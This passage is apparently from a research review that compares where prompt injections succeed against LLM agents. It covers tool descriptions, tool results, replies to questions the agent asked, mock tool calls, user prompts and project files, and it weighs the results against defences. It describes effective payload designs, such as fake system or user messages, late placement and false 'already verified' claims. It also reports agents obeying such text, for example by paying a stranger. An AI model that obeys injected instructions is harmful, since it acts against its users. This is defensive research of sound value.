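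The tool description and the tool result carry different content, although the paper describes it as the same content in two places. The description rate comes from the 50 tool-poisoning attacks and the result rate from the 24 injections. The paper matches content only within each family, between the tool side and the user's message. In its published examples, the poisoned description changes the recipient of an email the user wants to send, whereas the injected result contains an order, under a fake system heading, to abandon the task and send a new email. The second instruction is far more conspicuous and has less to do with what the user asked for.

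The user-message rates show how much the attacks themselves differ. These figures come from the published success counts, with tools available in both conditions.

| Group and attack | User message | Tool side | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-native, poisoned description | 60.4% | 53.3% | −7.1 |
| Agent-native, injected result | 26.1% | 6.7% | −19.4 |
| General, poisoned description | 90.1% | 46.0% | −44.0 |
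| General, injected result | 43.3% | 16.7% | −26.7 |

The injection payloads were much weaker even in the user's message, so much of the raw contrast comes from the attacks. Some of it remains for agent-native models, where moving the payload to a tool result reduced attack success more than moving it to a tool description. For general models, moving it to a description caused the larger drop in percentage points, but descriptions still kept a larger share of the user-message success rate (51%, compared with 38% for results). The conclusion for general models is therefore not secure, because it depends on the measure.

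Even the user-message baselines differ. In the tool-poisoning baseline, the user asks for the altered action in their own words. In the injection baseline, the user pastes an email containing the instruction and asks for a summary, so the instruction is already quoted from someone else.

*The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* avoids these problems by putting an identical payload in either the description or the result of the same tool. The paper tests 13 models on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and Slack tasks. The average success rate was 31.5% in descriptions and 37.5% in results, whereas Syed and Yasaei found the opposite order.

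The averages hide large differences between models, and which models look safest depends on the channel. Gemini 3 Flash followed the payload in 74.6% of runs when it was in the tool description and 8.8% when it was in the tool result. For GPT-4.1, the rates were 6.8% for descriptions and 54.9% for results. GPT-5.4 never followed a payload in a result, but averaged 29% for descriptions. A zero could mean that the model ignores instructions in results, or that it never called the attacker's tool and so never read them.

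A statistical test on all 6,830 attempts confirmed that the channel's effect depends on the model. The channel alone explained almost none of the variation. For a given model, the attacker's goal mattered even more than the channel. However, a model's weaker channel was fairly stable across tasks. When the researchers used three of the four task areas to guess the weaker channel in the remaining one, they were right 77% of the time.

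Three models appear in both studies, and the results conflict on at least two of them. On Llama 3.3 70B, attacks in tool results succeeded about a third of the time in both studies, but attacks in tool descriptions succeeded in 43% of Syed and Yasaei's runs and only 5% of runs in the matched test on AgentDojo. On GPT-OSS 20B, Syed and Yasaei measured 62% for descriptions and 8% for results, while the matched test measured 31% and 42%. The claim that models treat descriptions as instructions and results as data therefore holds only for some models and some attacks.

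Defences can also work in one channel and fail in the other. In tests of three models on the banking tasks, repeating the user's request to the model cut the success rate of attacks in tool results from 18.1% to 10.4%, but the rate for attacks in tool descriptions went from 51.1% to 54.6%. Marking off untrusted text with delimiters had little effect in either channel. A filter that withheld tools from the model stopped every attack in both channels, but the share of ordinary tasks the agents completed fell from 64.6% to 27.1%.

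### Attacks written for descriptions

The wording of the payload probably accounts for part of the disagreement over Llama 3.3. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), whose attack templates from *MCPTox* Syed and Yasaei adopted, argue that an effective payload in a tool description needs three parts: a condition for when to act, the action itself and a plausible reason for it. An attack in a tool result doesn't need the condition, because the model has just read the attack and can act on it immediately, whereas a description sits among many others until something makes it relevant.

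To test this, they took payloads from InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks in tool results, and put them in tool descriptions. On Qwen3 8B, these attacks succeeded in 0.1% of cases with the model's reasoning mode on and 0.0% with it off, while attacks written for descriptions succeeded in 41.8% and 14.0%, respectively. This result comes from one small model, and Wang and colleagues moved payloads in only one direction. Matched comparisons remove one source of bias by keeping the text identical, but this result shows that the text may still suit one channel better. The AgentDojo test used one main type of payload, so its low description rates for some models may partly reflect that choice. However, the payload can work in a description, since it succeeded there in 74.6% of cases on Gemini 3 Flash.

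Wang and colleagues built their benchmark from 45 real servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting models to outside tools. The benchmark has 353 genuine tools and 1,348 attacks. In each test, they added a poisoned tool to the system prompt alongside the server's real ones, gave the model an ordinary request and recorded which tools it tried to call. They counted an attack as successful only if the model misused a legitimate tool. In 18.9% of the unsuccessful attacks they analysed, the model called the poisoned tool itself, although an agent that does this is not safe.

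The average success rate across 20 model settings was 36.5%, and OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest, at 72.8%. The most successful attacks changed one input of an action the user had requested. Turning on reasoning mode made all four sizes of Qwen3 more vulnerable. The models almost never recognised the attacks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, in fewer than 3% of cases. These models are all from 2025 or earlier, so the rates themselves are out of date.

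Syed and Yasaei checked their results by running their ten models on the 379 public *MCPTox* cases from which software could extract a clear test of success. The model rankings from *MCPTox* and from their own tool-poisoning attacks had a correlation of 0.62, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation. With only ten models, the 95% interval runs from 0.05 to 0.87. Attack success rates were much lower on *MCPTox*, at 1.8% to 20.8%, compared with 16.0% to 72.7% on their own attacks. They attribute this to the more realistic tools and names in *MCPTox*. The check gives some support to their ranking of models on poisoned descriptions, but it can't support the asymmetry score because it had no user-message condition.

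### The system message in the middle

Syed and Yasaei found that a payload in the system message succeeded more often than one in tool text, but less often than one in the user's message with tools. If models followed the instruction hierarchy, tool text would still come last, but the system message would do at least as well as the user's message. The system-message payload succeeded in 49.7% of runs on agent-native models and 56.5% on general ones, compared with 52.5% and 77.7% for the user's message with tools. The gap is 3 points for agent-native models and 21 for general ones.

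Part of the explanation may be that only the system-message payload conflicts with another instruction. When the payload is in the user's message, the user is asking for the altered action. When it is in the system message, the user still asks for the email to go to a colleague, and the model has to overrule that request to complete the attack. The figures therefore don't prove that these models rank users above developers. They do show that a system message often failed to override the user, which shouldn't happen under a strict hierarchy unless the model recognised the instruction as harmful.

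Estévez found the opposite order on gpt-4o-mini, but the payload there was part of background text in both roles. Moving it from one role to the other changed its label but did not make it the user's own request.

### Inside the models

Syed and Yasaei looked for the cause of these differences in the activations of Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS 120B, using only the 50 tool-poisoning attacks. They had another model write a harmless version of each attack, of about the same length. They then trained linear probes (simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input) to tell the malicious prompts from the harmless ones.

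When trained and tested on the same channel, the probes on Llama were 87–99% accurate, depending on the layer. Probes trained on user messages were only 50–59% accurate on tool descriptions, little better than guessing. Probes trained on tool descriptions and tested on user messages reached 80% accuracy in an earlier layer but only 55% in the deepest layer tested. The probes had therefore not learned a general signal for malicious text. They may have learned partly from differences in style between the original attacks and the rewritten versions.

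The researchers then used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes. Copying from a malicious prompt into a harmless one, at layers 48 and 64 of Llama's 80, shifted the predicted next word towards the one for the malicious prompt, and copying in the opposite direction shifted it back. Syed and Yasaei conclude that the activations at these depths are necessary and sufficient for the model's response to the attack, and that the signal is too non-linear for a linear probe to find.

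The evidence for this is thin. In 44 of the 50 cases, Llama's first token was the same for the malicious and harmless prompts, so patching could not switch it. In the other six, patching produced the malicious prompt's token five times and restored the harmless prompt's token all six times. The first token is also weak evidence of whether the model would complete a tool call. In GPT-OSS 120B, patching recovered 8% of the difference between the prompts at the first layer, 67% about two-thirds of the way through and 100% at the last layer. The 100% is guaranteed because the model computes its next token from those activations. The probes' failure to transfer between channels also doesn't show that the signal is non-linear, since they worked well within each channel.

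Rodríguez and colleagues found more similarity between chat and tool use. In their models, an internal signal for harmful requests learned in ordinary chat also worked when tools were available, and vice versa. But the signal had to be stronger for a model to refuse when it had tools, so models complied with requests whose signal was strong enough for them to refuse in chat. Refusals with tools were also easier to break. On requests that a model had refused in both settings, an automated search for disruptive text succeeded more often, and in fewer steps, when the model had tools.

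The two findings are compatible because the experiments varied different things. Rodríguez and colleagues left the request in the user's message and changed the tools around it, while Syed and Yasaei moved the malicious text itself. A model could recognise a harmful request equally well with and without tools and still process an instruction differently when it comes from a tool description. Neither experiment measured which role the model attributed the instruction to, which requires probes trained on roles rather than on harmfulness.

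## One attack in a tool result, a user message and a reply the agent asked for

An agent that lacks a detail it needs, such as the date of a booking, has to ask the user. Some agents ask by calling a tool, and the user's answer comes back as the tool's result. The answer has the tool label, which ranks last in the instruction hierarchy, even though the user is supposed to have written it. *ASPI* (Sehwag, Shan and colleagues, 2026) compared attacks in such replies with attacks in ordinary tool results. The attacks worked better in the replies on nine of the ten models tested, often by a wide margin.

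### The AgentDojo environment

ASPI reuses the tasks of AgentDojo, the benchmark used in the matched test of tool descriptions and results. Each of AgentDojo's four environments has its own data, such as an inbox, a calendar or a bank account, and tools that read or change it. A user task is an ordinary request, such as paying the bill in a certain file. An injection task is something an attacker wants, such as having a security code emailed to a stranger. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) paired every user task with every injection task in the same environment, which made 629 test cases. Version 1.2.1 has 949, according to *SecOPD* (2026).

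Attackers can write only in certain places, such as the body of an email or a web page, and the software puts the attack where the agent will look if it calls the right tools for the user's task. When the run ends, a program checks whether the email went out or the money moved. No model judges the outcome, so an attack can't also fool the judge. However, *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that the attack text sometimes replaces content that the task needs, such as the details of the bill. An agent can then fail the user's task without obeying the attacker.

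The benchmark's standard attack text is written as an important message from the user. It includes the model's name and a request to do another task before the original one. Debenedetti and colleagues found that it worked in 57.7% of cases on GPT-4o, while three blunter wordings worked in 4–6%. Getting the user's or the model's name wrong roughly halved the success rate. Attacks near the end of a tool's result worked best, with success rates of up to 70%.

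### One task in eight conditions

Sehwag and colleagues, most of them at the data company Scale AI, built 728 cases from AgentDojo's pairs of user requests and attacker goals. In one, the user asks when their next yoga class is, and the attacker wants the agent to email every person the user is meeting that day. To make the agent ask a question, the researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro delete one detail from each request, in this case the word "yoga". When the agent asks which class the user means, another model answers as the user.

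The table follows this case through the eight conditions. The tool that asks the user a question is called `ask_user`.

| Where the attack is | The request is complete | The agent has to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | The agent searches the calendar and answers. | The user says "yoga" and the agent carries on. |
| Ordinary tool result | The calendar search returns the standard attack text along with the classes. | The user says "yoga", and then the calendar search returns the attack text. |
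| User's request or `ask_user` result | The user's request ends with the attacker's goal. | The `ask_user` result says "yoga" and continues with the standard attack text. |
| Later user message | A second user message states the attacker's goal. | A user message says "yoga" and works the attacker's goal into the answer. |

The software copies the conversation up to the agent's question and continues the copy in four ways, so the conditions on the right are identical up to the reply.

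The example also shows that it is hard to make an agent ask a question, because it could search the calendar for anything called a class instead. Sehwag and colleagues required a missing detail that no tool could supply, and had people check a sample of 200 cases, but the models still asked in only 54–81% of cases. The conditions on the right exclude the cases where the model didn't ask. An agent that asked in ordinary text got one more chance, with an instruction to use the tool. Many real assistants ask in ordinary text, and the answer then arrives as a user message.

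### Two tool results with different success rates

The table gives success rates for attacks placed in an ordinary tool result or in the user's request when that request is complete, and for attacks placed in the `ask_user` result after the agent asks a question.

| Model | Ordinary tool result | `ask_user` result | User's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 4.9% | 54.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 12.0% | 66.3% |
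| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 24.3% | 74.7% |
| o3 | 1.8% | 34.0% | 33.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.1% | 2.2% | 75.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.2% | 35.7% | 84.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.1% | 63.1% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 18.7% | 42.2% | 29.8% |
| Qwen3 235B | 41.9% | 63.2% | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 65.4% | 77.3% | 65.5% |

The two middle columns show rates for the same attack text under the same role label. The documentation for Scale AI's *ASPI Benchmark*, the code behind the test, specifies AgentDojo's standard text for both. The paper's appendix could mean that the simulated user reworded the attack to fit the question, but the documentation uses those versions only in the user-message condition. The tool label alone therefore does not determine how often a model follows the attack. These models also cannot simply have learned to recognise a well-known attack, because GPT-5.4 never followed it in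 an ordinary tool result but did in 12.0% of the replies it had asked for.

Six models have attack success rates between 0 and 2.2% for ordinary tool results. A tester who looked only at that column would have no reason to prefer Opus 4.7 to Gemini 3 Flash, although their rates in the `ask_user` column are 2.2% and 35.7%. The ranking is otherwise fairly stable. Only 5 of the 45 pairs swap places between the two columns, whereas 35 of 78 pairs did when *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* moved a payload between a tool's description and its result. Opus 4.7's average is low, but all its failures came from the travel tasks, where it obeyed 16.0% of attacks in ordinary results and 10.9% in replies.

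Sehwag and colleagues think the reply is dangerous because the agent has asked for it and expects it to contain something necessary for the task. That is plausible, but the two results also differ in other ways. The standard text is written as if it came from the user, which is odd in a calendar entry but normal in a user's answer. The honest part of the reply is usually only a few words long, so the attack comes at the end and makes up most of the text, and both features probably help an attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues found that late attacks worked best, and that GPT-4o was most vulnerable in the Slack tasks (92%), where attackers controlled much of what the tools returned.

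An agent also always gets the reply to its own question, but it may never reach an ordinary tool result that contains an attack. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) tested 20 scenarios and estimated a success rate of about 59% when the attack was in the agent's first tool result and 23% when it was in the second. Part of the drop came from tasks that didn't need a second call.

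ASPI lacks a useful control, which would attach the same text to an equally short result from another tool, such as a phone number lookup. If the attack worked nearly as well there, the agent's question would matter less than the length of the result.

### Separating state from channel

A reply the agent asked for differs from an ordinary tool result in both timing and source. Sehwag and colleagues call the timing the agent's state, which is either carrying out a clear request or resolving an unclear one. They treat `ask_user` as a separate channel, although it is labeled as a tool result.

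Let $T_{\text{clear}}$ be the ASR for an ordinary tool result when the request is complete, $T_{\text{asked}}$ the ASR for an ordinary tool result after the agent has asked a question, and $R$ the ASR for the reply itself. Then

$$R - T_{\text{clear}} = \underbrace{(T_{\text{asked}} - T_{\text{clear}})}_{\text{state}} + \underbrace{(R - T_{\text{asked}})}_{\text{channel}}.$$

The table gives each part in percentage points. The channel figures are differences between published rates, so some rows are off by 0.1 or 0.2 points.

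| Model | State | Channel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.2 | +4.7 | +4.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0 | +12.0 | +12.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +2.3 | +20.6 | +22.9 |
| o3 | −1.2 | +32.5 | +31.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +5.0 | +28.3 | +33.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −4.6 | +50.9 | +46.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | −2.5 | +27.7 | +25.2 |
| Qwen3 235B | −7.8 | +26.4 | +18.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −16.1 | +26.4 | +10.2 |

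Asking a question made only the two Gemini models reliably more vulnerable to attacks in ordinary tool results, and by no more than 5 points. It made DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3 235B and Kimi K2.5 less vulnerable. Sehwag and colleagues suggest that these models may trust incoming text less once they have noticed a gap in the request, but they didn't test this. The attack also arrives later in a longer conversation, which could have the same effect. Almost all of the increase comes from the reply, so the paper's title, *Seeking Ambiguity Clarification Amplifies Prompt Injection Vulnerability*, fits the combined result better than the effect of asking alone.

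The total for Kimi K2.5 is 46.3 points, although its published rates of 11.1% and 63.1% are 52 points apart. The 11.1% rate covers all 728 cases, while the 63.1% rate covers only the 54% in which Kimi asked a question. The 46.3-point total comes from comparing both conditions on the same cases. Sehwag and colleagues also checked the 68 cases in which all ten models asked a question, and the models ranked in nearly the same order.

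For someone running an agent, the risk also depends on how often the agent asks, which the restricted rates leave out. GPT-5.4 asked in 81% of the unclear cases and then obeyed 12% of the attacks, so an attacker who controlled every reply would succeed in about 10% of unclear requests. For Kimi the figure would be about 34%. Both estimates assume requests as unclear as ASPI's, which the researchers designed to provoke questions.

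An agent that never asked would avoid this risk, but guessing is risky too. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user leaves to outside content. On GPT-4o-mini with no defence, the standard attack succeeded in 87.5% of cases when the user left the choice of actions to the content, for instance by asking the agent to do everything on an online to-do list. It succeeded in 63.9% and 43.3% of cases in the two groups with more precise requests. The groups contain different tasks, so this isn't a matched comparison, but the same pattern appeared on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

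Sehwag and colleagues also report an effect of state for user messages, from +25.4 points for Qwen3 32B to −20.1 for Opus 4.7. Those figures are much harder to trust. With a complete request, each model saw the attacker's bare goal once. After a question, it saw three different replies containing the goal, and Scale AI's code counts the case as a success if any of the three worked. Three independent tries with a 35% chance each would succeed at least once in about 72.5% of cases. That is the rate ASPI reports for Qwen3 235B after a question, compared with 47.0% for the bare goal. The tries aren't independent, so the true rate per try is probably above 35%, but the extra tries could still explain some or all of the reported rise. Opus 4.7's fall is more convincing because it happened despite the extra tries.

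### When obeying the user counts as an attack

Six of the ten models carried out the attacker's goal in more than 60% of cases when the attack came at the end of the user's request, and Gemini 3 Flash did so in 84.5%. Sehwag and colleagues conclude that user messages remain the most effective route for an attack.

Most of these successes are hard to count as failures by the model, because the goal reads like something the user would write. In the yoga case, the instruction is to email everyone "I am meeting with today". *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that AgentDojo also runs the attackers' goals as ordinary user tasks to find out whether an agent can complete them. In those runs, complying is the correct behavior. The system message that Debenedetti and colleagues used names the user and their employer and gives advice on using tools,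 but it doesn't forbid any of these actions.

The ideal rate may still be below 100%. One of AgentDojo's attack goals is to send as much money as possible to an unfamiliar account, and a careful assistant might check before doing that even if the user seems to have asked for it.

The user-message rate is more useful as a baseline for the other channels. Opus 4.7 carried out the goal in 75.7% of cases when the request came from the user and 2.1% when it came in an ordinary tool result, so it clearly distinguishes between the two. DeepSeek V3.2's rates were 65.5% and 65.4%, so it apparently followed instructions in tool results about as readily as its user's. The comparison is rough because the wording differs between the two conditions, but that difference is unlikely to explain the contrast between the models.

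The same doubt applies to `ask_user`. If the user wrote the whole reply, the agent should normally do both things. Sehwag and colleagues describe three ways an outsider's words could get into the reply. The user might copy the answer from a document that an attacker has altered, the agent might put its question to a Slack channel or email thread where other people can answer, or the software that assembles the reply might include text from an untrusted source. ASPI's attack text fits the last two better, because it is presented as an important message from the user, and most people would notice if they were pasting that. A compromised agent can also use questions to help an attacker. In *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026), the agent asks the user for details that the attack still lacks.

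A model can't tell from the role label which of these situations it is in, but it can compare the reply with the question it asked. An agent that asked which class the user meant needs the name of a class. It could use that part of the reply and check with the user before emailing anyone, much as OpenAI wants its models to treat a pasted article with instructions in its postscript. Scale AI's summary of the research, *When AI Agents Ask, Attackers Can Answer* (Siegel, 2026), recommends treating every reply as potentially untrusted. Read strictly, that would stop the agent from using the answer at all, so agents seem to need some rule about which parts of a reply to accept.

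The user may not notice a successful attack, because in many cases the agent finished the user's task as well as the attacker's. Siegel considers this the most important kind of failure in the test. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed the user's task in 69.3% of cases when the reply contained an attack, not far below the 78.7% when it didn't. Models often completed both tasks even when they had asked for exactly the missing detail.

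### Two defences

Sehwag and colleagues tried two defences on the Gemini models. The prompt guard is a classifier that scans user messages and tool results and removes passages that look like injections. The tool filter uses a model to choose the tools the task needs and removes the rest, except `ask_user`. The last column of the table shows how often the agent completed the user's task after asking a question and getting an honest reply.

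| Model | Defence | ASR, `ask_user` result | ASR, user's request | Task completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | None | 35.7% | 84.5% | 55.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Prompt guard | 27.0% | 30.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Tool filter | 23.9% | 59.9% | 49.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | None | 24.3% | 74.7% | 78.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Prompt guard | 12.3% | 30.4% | 43.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Tool filter | 19.3% | 54.7% | 68.8% |

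On Gemini 3 Flash, the prompt guard stopped about a quarter of the successful attacks in replies and more than half of the legitimate work. It had a large effect on attacks in the user's request, but a guard that removes an extra instruction there would also remove one the user intended. The tool filter seems to offer the better trade-off on Flash. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the guard stopped more attacks but also prevented many more tasks from being completed.

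According to Siegel, the remaining attacks succeed because the answer and the malicious instruction often arrive in the same message, so a filter can't reliably remove one without damaging the other. The guard tries to separate them by splitting the text at blank lines and checking each piece separately. This may be part of the problem, since a piece that contains only the attacker's request can look like any other request.

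The tool filter works when the attack needs a tool that the task doesn't. In the yoga case, an agent left with only the calendar search and `ask_user` couldn't email anyone. The filter doesn't help when the task and the attack both require sending email. Debenedetti and colleagues found that in 17% of AgentDojo's original cases, the tools needed for the user's task were also enough for the attack.

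### A fixed attack text

ASPI did not include adaptive attackers, who revise their text after seeing what fails. AgentDojo's standard attack dates from 2024 and is public, so anyone building a model or a filter can test against it. The 0.0% rate for GPT-5.5 in ordinary tool results shows that the model resisted this attack there, but it is much weaker evidence that the model would resist a new one.

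Ma and colleagues measured how much tests with fixed attack text can overstate a defence's strength. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite injections over six rounds, telling it nothing about the target except how often each version had worked. On GPT-4o-mini, a filter called PIGuard stopped every standard attack, but 28.0% of the rewritten ones succeeded. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the attack success rate with the same filter rose from 0.0% to 4.6%. Defences that restrict what an agent can do held up better than those that look for suspicious text. With Progent, which limits the agent's tool calls to a policy based on the user's request, 7.7% of the rewritten attacks succeeded on GPT-4o-mini.

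Nobody has run such an attack on ASPI's replies. It would probably raise the success rate in both kinds of tool result, but the gap between them could narrow or widen. It could narrow on the strongest models, where the rate for ordinary results has more room to rise. But an attacker who can see the agent's question could widen it by writing a reply that sounds like a natural answer, which the standard text isn't designed to do.

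## Documents pasted by a user, returned by a tool or met on a web page

Published advice conflicts on where an application should put an untrusted document that a model has to read. Estévez recommends the user's message. Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections*, a guide for developers who use Claude, recommends tool results and rules out plain user text, because Anthropic trains Claude to be sceptical of instructions in tool results. Both advise against putting the document in the system message.

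### Grading answers through a mock tool

An application without a real tool can still put a document in a tool result by writing a conversation in which the model appears to have called one. Gros and Gleave (2026), in *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*, tested whether this makes models harder to manipulate. They mostly found the opposite, contrary to their expectations.

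The models acted as judges, grading answers written by someone else. In the first task, the judge saw a school maths problem, the correct answer and a candidate's answer, and had to mark the candidate's answer correct or incorrect. The attacker's text contained no solution but was written to be marked correct. In the second task, the judge scored a reply from 1 to 10, and a score of 5 or more counted as a successful attack. In the third, the judge compared two replies, and the attack succeeded if the judge preferred the attacker's reply to one from OpenAI's o3-mini.

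In the ordinary layout, the judge's instructions were in the system message and the candidate's answer in the user's message. The mock-tool layout moved only the answer. Gros and Gleave also tried both layouts with a warning that the answer was untrusted and might try to manipulate the verdict. The table gives the attack success rates for maths grading.

| Model | User message | Mock tool result | User message, with warning | Mock tool result, with warning |
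|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 60% | 2% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 75% | 97% | 65% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66% | 91% | 36% | 28% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57% | 91% | 52% | 85% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 26% | 53% | 34% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5 Flash | 52% | 80% | 36% | 68% |
| Qwen3 8B | 91% | 100% | 81% | 99% |

Delivering the attacks through the mock tool instead of the user's message raised their average success rate from 59% to 82%. The rate rose on all seven models, although GPT-5.4's rise could be chance. The warning almost eliminated successful attacks on GPT-5.4 in the user's message but had no effect on those in the tool result. With the warning, Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma resisted attacks more often when they came through the mock tool than in the user's message, but only Gemma's difference is too large to be chance.

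The other two tasks gave weaker results. In the scoring task, the mock tool clearly raised attack success on Qwen3 8B (from 42% to 96%) and Gemma (from 37% to 60%), but made no reliable difference on four other models. The software recorded the first score in the judge's reply, so a judge that repeated the attacker's "10" before settling on 1 counted as fooled. When Gros and Gleave reran the task using the last score, success rates fell, but attacks succeeded significantly more often in the mock-tool layouts in 11 of 18 comparisons. In the task with two replies, attacks rarely worked in either layout except on Qwen3 8B, where the mock tool raised the success rate from 14% to 53%. That model's verdicts on ordinary replies also shifted by about 20 points with the mock tool, so the attack may not account for the whole rise.

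Three other models wrote the attacks, revising them over seven rounds against each layout separately, and Gros and Gleave then tried the best attack from each search on 60 new questions. The rates therefore measure how easy it is to find a working attack for each layout, which is useful to a developer because real attackers would adapt too. Because the payloads were not matched across layouts, the rates don't measure the effect of moving the same text from one place to the other.

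Many of the successful attacks included a claim that the answer had already been checked and found correct. Gros and Gleave suspect that models accept this claim more readily in a tool result because tools are usually reliable about facts during training. An instruction hierarchy offers little protection here because it ranks whose instructions take priority, and a claim that an answer is correct isn't an instruction.

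Apart from the two Qwen models, the judges apparently answered without extended reasoning. When Gros and Gleave replayed the maths attacks on GPT-5.4 mini with reasoning turned on, the mock-tool success rate fell from 97% to 27% and the gap between layouts shrank. They didn't search for new attacks against the reasoning version, so an attacker who adapts would probably succeed more than 27% of the time. They also cite an earlier test from the paper on a defence called SecAlign, which used a simple fixed attack that told the model to ignore its instructions. Placed in a mock tool result, that attack succeeded only 1% of the time on GPT-4o mini.

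### An order from the user and an order from a tool

A model can be much less likely to obey a plain order when it arrives in a tool result than in a user message. Dave Fisher, who runs a one-person company called Revenant Systems, described two small experiments in a post on the forum LessWrong. In the first, a user asked Claude Opus 5 about the weather, and the payload was an order to ignore the question and reply only with a meaningless code. The model obeyed 0 of 6 times when the payload was in the tool result and 6 of 6 times when the same text was a user message.

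This is the ideal result for an instruction that only the user may give. With six runs in each condition, the 95% intervals are 0–46% and 54–100%, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the rates are very uncertain, and they come from one harmless instruction on one model.

Fisher concluded from this that the wording of an injection hardly matters, but the second experiment suggests that the requested output matters a lot. Fisher put every payload in a tool result and tested each wording six times on each of sixteen larger models. Requests to include the code somewhere in the answer succeeded in 85 of 96 attempts (88.5%), while requests for the code and nothing else succeeded in 33 (34.4%). A more aggressive version of the second request succeeded in 37, so tone made little difference.

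A model can meet the first demand and still tell the user about the weather, but the second requires it to abandon the user's task. Fisher argues that real attacks resemble the first kind, because attackers usually don't want the user to notice. The 54-point difference arose within a single channel and is larger than any controlled gap between channels that Syed and Yasaei measured. A comparison between channels can therefore be badly misleading if the payload in one requires a larger departure from the user's task.

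The 88.5% is not an estimate of how often harmful attacks succeed. In another of Fisher's tests, the payload asked a customer-support agent to send a stranger $500, and the agent made the payment in 34 of 144 attempts (23.6%). Some models also recognised the test. Qwen3.5 identified the injection in 62 of 86 runs but still obeyed it in 39, and its reasoning included attempts to work out what the tester wanted.

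### The user's prompt and the files beside it

Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026), in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, gave five models prompts containing industrial documents, such as safety data sheets and suppliers' bids, to turn into structured records. They put each attack either at a random point in the document or at the end of the prompt. Across 3,000 trials, 57.0% of the attacks in the document succeeded, compared with 73.2% of those at the end of the prompt.

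Text at the end of the prompt looks more like part of the request, and it is also closer to where the model starts writing. Watson and colleagues suggest that this closeness may explain the result, but their test can't separate the two differences.

The most successful attacks were instructions to replace a true fact with a false one. They worked every time on GPT-4o and 45% of the time on Claude Sonnet, which resisted nearly all the other kinds of attack. A correction to a document can look like ordinary information, as can a claim that an answer has passed a check.

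The gap between prompt and document was much wider for a coding agent. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) put the same payload in different places in a software project. Their paper, *Where You Inject Matters: The Trust Region Effect in LLM Agents*, shares only its main title with Estévez's article. The table shows how often an agent running on GPT-5.4 carried out three of the attacker's goals, counting only runs in which it read the payload.

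| Where the payload was | List every file for later collection | Write an insecure database query | Copy the system's account file |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the user's prompt | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tool description | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| README file | 86% | 79% | 17% |
| To-do file | 61% | 59% | 0% |
| Data file | 30% | 28% | 5% |
| Code file | 19% | 11% | 2% |

The first row is mostly a baseline, since a developer might reasonably ask for a list of files. The last four rows are more informative because all four kinds of file reach the model the same way, through its tools. README and to-do files normally tell people how to work on a project, so an agent has some reason to follow them, while a column of temperatures shouldn't contain instructions. GPT-5.4 seems to respond to this difference, much as OpenAI wants its models to trust a project's instruction file more than a stray download.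 The extra trust is also a weakness, because it extends to any instructions an attacker manages to add to the README.

The effect of the channel varied between models. On a set of office, banking and travel tasks, GPT-4o followed 55–64% of payloads in web pages and reviews and 19–36% of those in emails, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro was more vulnerable to shared documents and calendar entries. In coding runs, Gemini opened the README and to-do files less than 5% of the time, compared with 77–88% for code and data files. Counting only the runs where the model read the payload would therefore overstate the danger of a poisoned README for Gemini.

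Among the newest models, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 followed this payload less than 3% of the time in every set of tasks, too rarely to compare the places where it appeared. But Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate reached 67% in the coding tasks.

### Position within a document

Experiments disagree on where in a document an attack works best, but the three described here found that later positions worked better. On GPT-4o, Guo, Liu and colleagues measured success rates of 39.5% at the start of a text, 40.1% in the middle and 51.2% at the end. *LongPIBench* (2026), which tests long documents, found a larger effect in code review, where the rate rose from 53% on the first line to 87% on the last. *ToolHazard* (2026) found that attacks worked better in the later fields of a tool's response.

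However, *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) found the reverse for a plain instruction in a README file. Agents obeyed it 8% of the time when it came at the beginning, 4% in the middle and 2% at the end. The paper attributes this to agents treating the file as documentation once they have read most of it. When the same instruction imitated a system message, it worked best at the end.

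Defences can also change the best position. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) tested attacks that try to plant false entries in an assistant's long-term memory, with a defence called spotlighting that marks untrusted text. On Kimi K2.6, attack text placed before the document succeeded in 0% and 6% of cases on two sets of tasks, compared with 16% and 61% when it was placed a quarter of the way into the document. A tester who always puts the payload at the end may therefore be using the most effective position for one attack and one of the least effective for another.

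The order in which an agent reads documents seems to matter less, provided that it reads them all. Guo, Liu and colleagues ran one task with four sources in all 24 possible orders, for a total of 1,440 runs. GPT-5.4 followed the payload in 3.5–6.8% of cases, with no clear trend from the first source to the last. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* found no successes when the payload was in the fourth or fifth tool result, but its rates include runs in which the model never read the payload.

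### A forum, a file store and a chat
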